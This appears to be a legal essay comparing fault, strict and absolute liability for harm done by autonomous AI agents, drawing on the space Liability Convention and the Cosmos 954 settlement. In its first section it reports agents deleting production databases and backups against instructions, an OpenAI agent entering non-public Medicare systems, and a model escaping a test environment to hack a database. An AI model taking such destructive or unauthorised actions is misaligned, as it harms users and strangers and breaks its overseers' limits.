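# Absolute and Fault Liability for Harms Caused by Autonomous AI Systems

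## Fault, strict and absolute liability, and the harms at issue

In civil law, liability is a duty to pay for harm to someone else. People ordinarily bear the cost of their own injuries and losses unless the law makes someone else liable. Under fault liability, most often negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take the care the law required. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm that its activity or product caused, however careful it was, though some defences usually remain available. Absolute liability, which is rare, is strict liability with almost no defences. The leading example in international law is the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (the Liability Convention), under which states pay for damage their space objects do on the ground.

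Legislators and scholars now disagree about which standard should govern AI systems that act on their own. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision or instruction, and "autonomous system" means the same thing here. Such a system can run code, send messages, spend money and delete files. Its model comes from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. There is usually also a deployer, a person or company that puts the model to use in a product, service or task. One company can be both.

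A victim cannot sue the agent, because it has no money and no legal personality. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a 2025 California statute stops defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously. Autonomy matters mainly because it makes fault harder to find. When a person misuses a tool, a court can examine that person's decision, but when an agent takes a step that nobody ordered, the court has to look back to how the developer trained and tested the model or how the deployer set it up.

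### The elements of a claim

Under American law, a person who sues for negligence must usually prove four things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty, usually a duty of reasonable care. Motorists owe one to pedestrians and other drivers. Frontier AI developers owe one too. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, a company owes this general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only to its customers.

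The next element is breach, a failure to take due care. Courts tend to examine this narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the danger to other people.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. This second requirement usually means that the defendant could have anticipated that kind of injury. Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but courts are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, such as a business's lost revenue.

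Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove breach but must still prove causation and damage. The question of whether the defendant owed a duty of care is replaced by whether the harm came from something the rule covers. Weil's examples are a neighbour's pet tiger and a contractor's dynamite. If the tiger bites someone's hand, its owner must pay for the injury even after taking every reasonable precaution. Product liability works a little differently. A person injured by a product must show that it was defective when the defendant sold it, but not that anyone was careless in making it.

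Like strict liability, absolute liability does not require the claimant to prove breach, but it also removes nearly all of the defendant's defenses. The claimant must still prove causation and damage.

### One case under three standards

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its records system and tells it to merge duplicate files. The agent deletes all the records and their backups. The hospital cancels a week of surgeries. A doctor who can no longer see a patient's penicillin allergy prescribes the drug, and the patient survives with lasting injuries. The hospital and the patient both sue the frontier developer whose model runs the agent.

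The case is invented, but similar events have happened. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. Some of the rental businesses PocketOS serves could barely operate during an outage of more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported a similar loss in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

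Hospitals are adopting the same kind of tool. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey also found that 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. A digital security company commissioned the survey, so the figures may be too high.

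Fault liability depends on what the developer did before release. If it ran the tests that careful competitors run and found no behaviour like this, it will probably win against both claimants. Weil argues more generally that a developer that has done the standard training, testing and evaluation is unlikely to be liable in negligence. If the developer skipped a standard test of how its agents handle irreversible commands, the patient has a case, but she must also show that the test would have led to a fix and that the fix would have saved her record.

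The hospital has a further difficulty because much of its loss is income from cancelled operations. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The hospital's contract with the developer may also limit its claim.

Under strict liability, the developer's test results no longer matter. The patient wins by showing that the agent deleted her record and that the missing record led to the prescription. If the rule is a product liability rule, she must also show a defect, which should not be hard because the agent destroyed an archive it was told to tidy. The hospital has a weaker claim because the developer can still cite the hospital's own conduct. If the developer's manual warned customers never to give the agent permission to delete backups, and the hospital gave that permission anyway, a court may well reduce the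 award or refuse it.

Under absolute liability modeled on the space treaty, the hospital's ordinary carelessness no longer affects its claim. The hospital recovers for the damage the rule covers unless the developer proves something close to recklessness, such as that the hospital's managers knew the agent was deleting files and left it running.

The claim against the developer fails under every standard if the activity logs disappeared with the archive and nobody can establish whether the agent or a technician issued the command, because the claimants cannot prove causation. Compensation for the cancelled operations also remains doubtful, since no-fault rules usually centre on injury and property damage. Removing the fault requirement therefore helps most where the victim knows which system caused the harm but cannot find out how careful its developer was.

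Lawyers and campaigners use the terms "strict liability" and "absolute liability" inconsistently. Pedrazzi (2008), *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, explains that absolute liability in principle gives the defendant no way to avoid liability, but notes that the Liability Convention makes an exception for gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes a model bill for US state legislatures in Tsalidis (2026), *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would impose "strict liability" on frontier developers, yet its web address ends in "absolute-liability". A footnote in Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, citing *Black's Law Dictionary*, describes strict liability as the breach of an "absolute duty" to make something safe. In Australian criminal law, the only difference is that strict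 liability allows a defence of reasonable mistake of fact and absolute liability does not. The country's Attorney-General's Department calls "absolute" an accepted misnomer because the other defences remain available. The defences a proposal allows are therefore a better guide to its content than its label.

### Who pays

The standard of liability determines what the patient must prove, but not who pays her if she wins. The developer or its insurer might pay. A government might pay instead, either because the law makes the state itself liable or because the state has guaranteed the developer's debt. Both count as state-backed liability.

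Whether liability requires proof of fault and whether the state pays are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers exist or have been seriously proposed. People often run the questions together because the space treaty's best-known rule settles both at once by making the state pay without proof of fault.

| | A company or its insurer pays | A state pays |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim must prove fault** | Ordinary negligence, such as a claim against a driver who was looking at a phone | Collisions between space objects in orbit, under the Liability Convention; many claims over the conduct of US federal employees, under the Federal Tort Claims Act |
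| **The victim need not prove fault** | Blasting, wild animals, defective products; the Future of Life Institute's model bill | Damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, under the Liability Convention |

The Liability Convention makes states liable in every case it covers, but removes the need to prove fault only for damage on the ground and to aircraft. Whether governments should be liable for harm caused by AI companies is therefore a separate question from whether liability should be strict, so that victims need not prove carelessness. An argument for one does not establish the other.

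Haykel discusses a no-fault compensation scheme, which falls outside the table and pays victims promptly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme can compensate the patient, but whether it also gives the developer a reason to be careful depends on who finances it and on what terms.

### Three kinds of harm

The case for any of these rules also depends on the harm. Most of the losses that AI agents have caused so far fell on the people using them. Haykel reports that OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and that Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's mistaken advice about bereavement fares after a British Columbia tribunal ruled against the airline in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a more expensive accident. Users like these chose the tool or dealt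 with the company that offered it. Businesses among them can negotiate terms, keep backups and buy insurance, and contract and consumer law already cover many of these users' losses. The hospital in the example belongs to this group, but its patient does not because she never chose the agent.

Strangers are in a worse position. If the agent instead belonged to a company on another continent and broke into the hospital's network while working on an unrelated task, the hospital would have no contract with anyone involved and would have had no chance to take precautions against this particular system.

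Something like this happened in Australia on 18 June 2026. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent looking for health-spending statistics got into non-public parts of several government systems, including a portal of the public insurer Medicare, and reportedly wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI was running the agent for an internal evaluation, so no separate deployer was involved. The company found the activity in August and told Services Australia on 10 September. A month after the Medicare breach, an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and, in Ramakrishnan's account, hacked another company's online database.

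Both incidents are stronger evidence that agents can reach strangers than that agents seriously injure them. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records, and that Australia's prime minister said he believed no personal information had been accessed at that stage. A claimant in the Medicare case could easily name the defendant, but might struggle to show any damage beyond the cost of investigating. Strangers are still the closest match to the people whom the space treaty's absolute rule protects, and whom Pedrazzi calls "innocent victims". The treaty excludes foreigners who were taking part in operating the space object.

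The remaining category is catastrophes, for which Tsalidis's bill would set the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a flaw that killed one patient in each of a hundred hospitals in that time would count. Opponents of wide liability use similar numbers. An Illinois bill to limit lawsuits against developers, which OpenAI supported, set its threshold for "critical harms" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

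Nobody can pay for the largest catastrophes. Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would exceed any plausible insurance policy and bankrupt the developer, making it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Once a company faces bankruptcy, the threat of even larger damages gives it no further reason for caution.

### What liability is for

The best rule also depends on what liability is supposed to achieve. The Congressional Research Service lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as its aims. Punishment is part of a broader aim, fairness, which concerns who ought to bear a loss, whether or not anyone behaved badly.

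Compensation and deterrence can require different things. To be compensated, the injured patient needs a payer who is solvent and pays soon, and a government does well on both counts. Deterrence requires that whoever could have prevented the accident has to pay. If the state pays the patient and never recovers the money, the developer has no more reason to take care than before. Weil relies on this distinction in discussing American law, which caps what the operator of a nuclear plant can owe. He argues that such a cap makes sense only to someone who sees liability mainly as a way of compensating victims.

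Fairness gives less definite guidance. Pedrazzi thinks the Liability Convention rests on sharing losses equitably when an activity benefits humanity but is also dangerous, and many people would describe AI that way. But Ramakrishnan finds both the law and ordinary moral thinking divided over when fairness calls for strict liability and when it calls for proof of fault. He concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits, partly because these plausibly outweigh justice between two parties to a lawsuit when the risk is something like a biological catastrophe. That reason is much weaker when a wrong prescription harms one patient, because much of the dispute is then about who should bear the loss.

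## How the space treaty makes states pay

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) has 28 articles, more of which cover how a state brings a claim than when another state is liable. Its stated aim is to ensure that victims are promptly paid full and equitable compensation.

An invented accident helps show how the articles fit together. A Dutch company builds a communications satellite and pays for its launch on an Indian government rocket from Indian soil. Years later the satellite falls out of orbit, and a piece hits a farm in Peru, injuring the farmer and destroying a barn.

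### What counts as damage, and who owes

Article I covers death, injury and other harm to health, as well as loss of or damage to property. The farmer's injury and the barn both qualify. Pedrazzi thinks the drafters mainly had physical impact in mind, and perhaps contamination following an impact. Lawyers still debate whether the definition extends to harm a satellite causes in other ways, such as through its radio signals. They also disagree about indirect losses, and Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, cites commentators on both sides.

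The "launching State" owes compensation. A state qualifies if it launches a space object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. "Launching" includes failed attempts. "Space object" includes component parts and the rocket, and most commentators think it covers debris too.

India is clearly a launching State here. Whether the Netherlands is one too depends partly on the word "procures", which the Convention does not define. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) reports that during the negotiations the United States suggested covering any state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch, and Japan thought that manufacturing the object would not be enough by itself. The answer is also uncertain because a company bought this launch, and the Convention has no express rule on private launches. The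 Outer Space Treaty, discussed below, probably makes the Netherlands liable anyway.

Once a state is a launching State, it remains one. If the Dutch company sells the orbiting satellite to a Brazilian firm, India still owes compensation for whatever the satellite hits, and the sale does not make Brazil a launching State. A separate 1975 convention requires launching States to register their space objects, so Peru should be able to find at least one state to claim against.

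### Ground and orbit

Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. Peru has to prove that the debris came from this satellite and that it injured the farmer and destroyed the barn.

If the satellite had hit a Japanese satellite in orbit, Article III would apply instead. The launching State would then owe compensation only if the damage was due to its own fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault. According to Li, the drafters deliberately omitted a standard of care because accidents in orbit seemed unlikely at the time and negotiating a standard would have delayed the treaty.

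Article IV covers collisions that harm a third country. If the Dutch and Japanese satellites collide and the wreckage lands on the Peruvian farm, the launching States of both satellites are absolutely liable to Peru. Their liability is also joint and several, so Peru can recover the whole loss from any of them. The States then divide the cost according to how far each was at fault, or equally if nobody can establish that. Disputes over fault cannot delay or defeat Peru's claim. If the wreckage destroys a third country's satellite instead, that country has to prove fault.

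Article V applies joint and several liability to joint launches, and counts the state that provides the territory or facility as a participant. Peru could collect its full compensation from India, which could then seek a contribution from the Netherlands. The two governments may agree on their shares in advance, but their agreement does not reduce what Peru can claim from either.

Article VI provides the only defence to absolute liability. India owes less to the extent that it proves that Peru, or people Peru represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. A farmer who carelessly ignored a warning to take shelter would probably still recover in full. The Article makes no exception for natural disasters or sabotage by outsiders, so a launching State appears to owe compensation even if hackers in another country seized the satellite and crashed it. India loses the Article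 VI defence if the damage resulted from its own violations of international law.

Article VII of the Convention excludes damage that a launching State's space object does to that state's own nationals. A Dutch tourist injured at the farm could not use the Convention against the Netherlands and would have to rely on national law. The Article also excludes foreigners while they are helping to operate the object, or while they are near a planned launch or recovery site at the launching State's invitation. An Italian working paper from the negotiations, quoted by the International Institute of Space Law, justified excluding personnel because the launching State's labour law and their existing agreements with that state protected them. Li points out that as more countries take part in each launch, the nationality rule becomes more likely to exclude a victim, because the victim's own state is more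 likely to be one of the launching States.

### Bringing the claim

The farmer cannot bring a claim under the Convention himself. Article VIII gives that right to states, starting with the victim's state of nationality. If that state makes no claim, the state where the damage happened may claim, and after that the state where the victim permanently resides. If all of them decline, perhaps because they do not want to offend the launching state, the Convention gives the farmer no remedy.

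Peru presents its claim through diplomatic channels, within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching State. If Peru could not reasonably have known the relevant facts, the year starts when it learned them or should have. It can revise the claim until a year after the full extent of the damage becomes known, which would help if the farmer's injuries proved worse than they first seemed.

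Under Article XI, Peru can bring a claim without waiting for the farmer to try the Indian or Dutch courts first, a step that international claims commonly require. He can still sue there, but while his case is running Peru cannot pursue a Convention claim for the same damage.

Article XII requires compensation to restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage, and there is no cap on the amount. Li reports a prevailing view that punitive damages have no separate role, because a tribunal can already award whatever sum it considers just.

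If the two states have not settled after a year of negotiation, either can demand a Claims Commission. Each state appoints one member, and together they choose a chair. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If India refuses to appoint its own member, the chair can decide the case alone at Peru's request. The commission normally has a year to publish a reasoned award, so Peru could expect a decision about two and a half years after submitting its documents.

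India therefore cannot prevent a ruling, but under Article XIX the ruling is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. Pedrazzi regards the claims procedure as the Convention's main flaw. No claim has yet gone before a commission, and the only formal claim so far, over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, ended in a negotiated payment.

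### Why states agreed to this

The negotiations took almost a decade. In Li's account, the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the bargaining, with Hungary as an intermediary for the Soviet side, while India hosted informal talks and Austria worked out some of the details. The four main questions were whether a victim should have to show fault, how much compensation was due, whether victims had to go through local courts first, and how to stop negotiations from continuing indefinitely. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in November 1971, and it came into force the following September. By the end of November 2024, 100 countries had ratified it.

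Li gives several reasons why absolute liability made sense at the time. Governments ran almost all space activity and received its benefits. Launches were dangerous and poorly understood. After an accident, the launching State was likely to hold all the useful evidence, so a foreign victim who had to prove negligence would usually fail. Absolute liability also gave launching States a reason to protect bystanders. The lack of a binding award probably made unlimited liability easier to accept, since a government could still refuse to pay a claim it thought excessive.

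None of this required states to admit that launching satellites was wrong. Pedrazzi and some other scholars think the duty to pay arises whether or not the launching State has broken any rule. But Stephan Hobe, a contributor to Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, describes liability as the consequence of an unlawful act.

The standard differs between the ground and orbit because of what the victim could have done to avoid the harm. The Peruvian farmer had no part in the decision to launch and cannot move his barn. Passengers on an airliner are in much the same position. A satellite operator has chosen to enter orbit, can often track other objects and steer away from them, and exposes other operators to the same kind of danger it faces.

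Absolute liability also works less well when both parties created the risk. If the Dutch and Japanese satellites destroyed each other, each side would have to compensate the other for its lost satellite, so the owner of the cheaper satellite would pay more. A fault rule at least provides a reason for putting the loss on one side, but only if someone can establish what a careful operator would have done. The Convention contains no guidance on that.

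### How private launches became the state's problem

Under general international law, a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, however, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. The "appropriate" state must also authorise private activities and continually supervise them.

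This arrangement was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to permit it. Companies could operate in space if a government took responsibility for them. Article VII of the same treaty makes launching States liable for damage, without mentioning fault. The Liability Convention developed this general provision into the separate rules for damage on the ground and in orbit.

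Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI goes. Pedrazzi has argued that a state should not be responsible if it can show that it authorised and supervised the company properly. Under the stricter, prevailing view, the company's space activity counts as the state's own. The Dutch company's purchase of a launch is then an act of the Netherlands, which makes the Netherlands a launching State alongside India. The same reasoning closes a possible loophole for companies that launch from the high seas, where no territorial state can be held liable.

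Governments have a reason to control activities that could expose them to unlimited liability. Several spacefaring countries now have licensing laws, which mostly cover launches from their territory and space activities by their citizens and companies abroad. Pedrazzi sees the breadth of these laws as a precaution against the broadest readings of the treaty. In 2004 the UN General Assembly recommended that states conducting space activities consider passing such laws.

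A state can also use a licence to pass the cost on to the company. The Liability Convention gives a state that has paid a victim a right to recover money from other states in a joint launch, but not from the company whose satellite caused the damage. Each country has to create that right by statute or as a condition of the licence. Luxembourg, for example, holds companies based there liable for any damage their space activities cause, according to Li. South Korea has a Space Liability Act, which the European Space Agency includes in its list of legal texts, *Liability/ Responsibility*.

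Lulu Makapela, another contributor to Bratu and colleagues' collection, argues that states should also require insurance so that they do not have to pay their companies' debts. Makapela admits that the cost of insurance can keep out new entrants, especially in developing countries. Viikari (2009) writes that the Convention's absolute and unlimited liability raises the cost of space activities even for less serious accidents, and that the worst accidents could cost more than any single spacefaring entity can pay.

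Recourse determines whether the Convention deters anyone outside government. A Dutch company that has to repay the Netherlands has about as much reason to be careful as under ordinary strict liability, up to the limit of its assets. Without recourse, the only pressure on the company comes from its licence.

### When software steers the satellite

The Convention already applies to machines that make some decisions without a human operator. The International Institute of Space Law cites SpaceX's Dragon and the European Sentinel-1 satellite as spacecraft that use AI for tasks such as docking and avoiding collisions. In 2021 a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb spacecraft came dangerously close. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, reports that both companies' automated systems detected the danger, and that the incident started a debate about how such systems should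 communicate and coordinate.

Suppose an AI system steers the Dutch satellite, misreads its sensor data and fires the thrusters, sending the satellite down onto the Peruvian farm. Peru's claim is the same as before. Peru must connect the debris to the satellite and the satellite to a launching State, and nobody needs to examine the software. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, worry that autonomy could leave some damage with no liable party. But in a passage that Li quotes, they see no particular difficulty with absolute liability. In their view, states must pay for damage on the ground however autonomous the space object is.

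Liability under Article II of the Liability Convention depends on which space object caused the damage. The article does not require a human decision to have caused the accident, and it already covers dead satellites and fragments that nobody can steer.

The fault rule is harder to apply. Suppose the AI makes the same mistake, but the satellite stays in orbit and hits the Japanese one. Japan must now prove that a launching State, or persons for whom that State is responsible, were at fault. The software is not a person, so Japan has to find a human failure in the software's design, testing or deployment. Evidence about accidents in orbit was already hard to obtain. Japan may now also need training records from a software developer, and there is no agreed standard for judging those records.

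The developer may also be in a country that had nothing to do with the launch. The International Institute of Space Law gives the example of a satellite operated from one state, running AI from a company in a second, with a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Its working group could not agree on which state is responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. One member thought it could be the developer's state, because that state is probably the only one able to supervise updates and maintenance. Others preferred the state that deploys and controls the satellite. The group also recorded an argument that developing AI, like making solar panels for a satellite, is not a space activity.

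Some lawyers find these worries exaggerated. The same study describes the view that an AI malfunction is just another software fault, which existing product liability law can handle. Product liability law may help Japan's satellite company sue the developer in a national court, but it does not supply the standard of care that Article III lacks.

### Proposals for reform

Li proposes international standards of care for AI in space, with stricter requirements for systems that leave humans less control. Gabriele Redigonda, also writing in Bratu and colleagues' collection, suggests starting with existing guidelines, such as those a UN committee adopted in 2019 on keeping space activities sustainable. Tracking data could then help show whether an operator had followed them. This approach looks easier than amending the treaty, and it would also be useful for satellites with human operators.

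Li also wants to widen the definition of launching State to include states that procure or control the AI on board, and private companies. He fears that victims may otherwise go without a remedy, because the existing launching States could blame an autonomous system. They could plausibly raise that defence for damage in orbit, but it would not defeat a claim under Article II. The International Institute of Space Law is less concerned about identifying a defendant, since a victim can usually trace at least the state that registered the satellite. It proposes clarifying the law by treating AI software as a component of the space object that carries it.

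Li's most far-reaching proposal would narrow absolute liability for damage on the ground. A launching state would be absolutely liable for an AI-controlled object only if the AI lacked proper certification for space operations. If the certification was adequate, the victim's state would have to prove a breach of the new standards of care. Li argues that launching states have less control over autonomous systems than over older spacecraft, so absolute liability is less fair and gives them less incentive to be careful. He adds that victims now have better access to information about accidents. He would keep the present rule until widely accepted certification standards exist.

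Neither argument is very persuasive. A launching State still decides whether to allow an autonomous satellite to fly, even if it cannot control each manoeuvre. As evidence of better access to information, Li cites mostly spaceflight websites, a survey of AI in space and public notices about failed launches, which are unlikely to show why a particular AI system fired its thrusters. Elsewhere in the article, Li himself says that fault is difficult to prove because AI decisions can be hard to decipher. Under his reform, the Peruvian farmer's government would have the same difficulty proving fault.

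The International Institute of Space Law's working group, by contrast, recommends removing fault from some disputes because it is hard to establish when AI is involved. For passengers and cargo, it proposes a rule based on the 1999 Montreal Convention, which governs airline liability. Claimants would have to prove only an accident and its connection to their loss, and the space carrier could escape or reduce liability by proving that the claimant was negligent. The treaty could also classify the AI as the carrier's agent, so that its mistakes would count as the carrier's. For damage more generally, the group wants operators of AI-controlled spacecraft to pay first, backed by compulsory insurance and an international fund. When a satellite changes operators in orbit, liability would pass to the new operator, because that operator is in the best position to manage the risk.

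## Cosmos 954 and the claims that were never brought

Only one formal claim under the Liability Convention is public. Canada presented it to the Soviet Union after the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada in 1978. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), in the space law collection of Japan's space agency, JAXA, contains Canada's Statement of Claim and the Protocol that ended the dispute.

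### The crash and the search

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 to track ships by radar. *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) explains that the satellite had to fly low, where solar panels would have caused too much drag, so its designers gave it a small reactor instead. After the mission ended, they planned to boost the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If the boost failed, they expected the heat of re-entry to destroy the reactor.

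Ground controllers lost control of the satellite that October, and the boost never happened. The United States, which had been tracking the satellite, warned Canada and other allies on 18 January 1978, but the Soviet Union gave Canada no warning.

Cosmos 954 came down on 24 January and scattered debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. That day, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that any pollution would be minor and offered to send specialists. Canada declined the offer and asked for technical details of the reactor, but did not receive the most useful answers until 31 May.

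Canadian and American teams searched until mid-October, with a break for the spring thaw. *Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018) describes aircraft flying search patterns with radiation detectors while helicopters carried recovery crews to the debris, in temperatures that fell below −40°C. The teams collected about 65 kilograms of material. All but one or two of the pieces were radioactive, and some gave off enough radiation to kill. But most of the reactor's fuel had vaporised high in the atmosphere, and the searchers recovered only about 0.1% of the power source, according to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*.

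Canada had little trouble proving where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet representative acknowledged the debris at a UN committee meeting three weeks after the crash.

### What Canada asked for

The search cost Canada almost C$14 million, but it claimed less than half of that.

| | Cost to Canada (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
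| Phase I, 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II, 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

The government claimed only its incremental costs, the money it would not have spent without the crash. It left out the ordinary wages of soldiers and officials, whom it would have paid anyway. Lee and Sproule (1989), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris*, attribute this choice to a strict reading of the restoration rule in Article XII of the Convention.

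Canada also did not ask for interest on its losses, though Schwartz and Berlin (1982) note in *After the Fall* that it could have. It left out the cost of American help, which they put at about $3 million, because the United States had never made repayment a condition of helping.

Canada sent its claim on 23 January 1979. Schwartz and Berlin give that date for the Statement of Claim in a footnote, but give 23 March in their main text. An editorial note in *Canada* (1979), a reprint of the diplomatic papers, supports the January date, and *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (Christol, 1980) cites a Canadian government communiqué from the same day. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the claim two days later in *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979). According to the editorial note, Canada sent a second diplomatic note on 15 March with a schedule of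 Phase II costs and a list of the debris. This second note also corrected the Phase II costs downwards, so the totals in the table are slightly too high.

The date of the claim matters because the Convention sets a one-year deadline, which Canada met with a day to spare. Had Canada filed in March, the Soviet Union could have objected that the claim was late, since its ambassador had acknowledged the satellite on the day it fell.

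### Whether a clean-up is damage

Canada relied mainly on absolute liability under Article II of the Convention. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. It also invoked the Outer Space Treaty and general international law, arguing that the satellite had violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle.

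Schwartz and Berlin doubt that these additional grounds would have helped. They think a state that relies on the Convention's absolute liability must also accept its limits, including a definition of damage that leaves out affronts to sovereignty. The claim therefore depended on whether Canada had suffered damage in the Convention's sense. Canada had claimed only the cost of finding and removing debris, and nothing for injuries or ruined buildings.

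Peter Haanappel, a legal scholar writing in 1978, thought this ruled out a claim. He saw no measurable harm to the Canadian environment, and argued that the Convention's definition of damage could not cover the cost of preventing harm.

Schwartz and Berlin reply that the contamination was itself the damage, because people value land for what they can do with it, and that the clean-up repaired that damage. They compare the search to a case in which one country's army strays over a border during an exercise, lays mines and cannot remember where. The neighbouring country has to sweep the whole area before anyone can use it again. They argue that it should recover the cost of the entire sweep, even if it finds only a few mines.

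They would go further and allow claims for prevention alone. A homeowner who puts out a fire in the house can recover the cost from whoever started it. They argue it would be odd to refuse the same to a neighbour who dug a trench and stopped the fire before it arrived. But they would not let a country charge launching states for a permanent team on standby for falling satellites, because that expense is not tied to a particular threat.

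Their argument is convincing for debris that could kill anyone who picked it up. It is harder to apply when the danger is doubtful, because the claimant decides how widely to search and therefore how much the search costs. Soviet officials hinted at this objection in May 1978, when they told Canada they would have called off such a search on their own territory. Schwartz and Berlin answer that the defendant can challenge unreasonable clean-up costs. No tribunal has ruled on this point. It would also matter to a government trying to recover the cost of investigating a foreign AI agent's intrusion into its computer systems.

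### Three million dollars

In a note of 2 May 1979, the Soviet Union pointed to treaty provisions on the return of astronauts and space objects that come down in other countries, which Schwartz and Berlin read as evidence that states are expected to tolerate accidental landings. In September a Soviet diplomat promised a response to Canada's claim, but Christol reports that Canada was still waiting for it at the end of October.

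Negotiators met in February, June and November 1980. By the first meeting, a year had passed since Canada presented its claim, so either government could have demanded a Claims Commission, though neither did. The prospect of a commission may have encouraged the Soviet Union to negotiate, but the timing could be a coincidence.

Canada and the Soviet Union signed the Protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, which Canada accepted as full settlement of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration. The official text (Government of Canada, 1981) contains no admission of liability or reference to the Convention.

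Canada therefore recovered 49.7% of its claim and 21.5% of its total costs. Adding the cost of American help would bring the second figure below 20%. The settlement came 26 months after the claim and 38 months after the crash. Canadian prices were rising by around 10% a year, so the money was worth noticeably less than it would have been in 1978.

The Protocol also ended Canada's right to seek more compensation if further damage came to light, a right Canada had reserved in its Statement of Claim. The claim itself had covered only the government's expenses. Dean and Lackenbauer quote a local emergency official who worried that a trapper might pocket a highly radioactive rod that the searchers had missed. Some residents later blamed illnesses on the satellite, though nobody has established a connection.

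Commentators disagree about the settlement's significance for the Convention. Pietkiewicz argues that states have never really applied the Convention, and even calls its provisions dead. He points out that the two governments settled through diplomacy and never set up a commission, and that the Protocol gives no legal basis for the payment.

This goes too far. Article 2 of the Protocol expressly settles "the claim advanced by Canada", and Canada had based that claim primarily on the Convention. The Convention also requires states to try diplomacy before they can ask for a commission, so a negotiated payment is one of the outcomes its drafters had in mind. Pietkiewicz writes elsewhere in the article that the Convention gave the two countries a reliable basis for settling their dispute. Dean and Lackenbauer report that Canadian legal experts also thought it was important in securing the payment.

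Other critics accept that the Convention applied but think it produced too little money. Lee and Sproule call this an oversimplification, saying that the sum also reflected earlier lump-sum settlements between states, political considerations and whether it was worth prolonging the talks. These were good reasons for Canada to accept half, but half of a deliberately modest claim is not the "full" compensation that the Convention provides for. A private victim with medical bills might find the same discount much harder to bear.

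### Incidents without a claim

Debris had landed in foreign countries many times before. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which one country's rocket or satellite fragments turned up in another. The only known casualty was a cow in Cuba. Students in Havana marched to the American embassy with cattle to demand compensation, but Schwartz and Berlin found no record of a formal claim.

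The American space station Skylab broke up on 11 July 1979, six months after Canada filed its claim, and dropped tons of debris on the Australian desert. A few days earlier, NASA's general counsel had promised that the United States would pay for any damage, and that claimants would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. Nobody reported any damage, so Australia had nothing to claim. Schwartz and Berlin think that countries under Skylab's path might have had a case for the cost of serious precautions, but most had spent so little that a claim would have looked petty.

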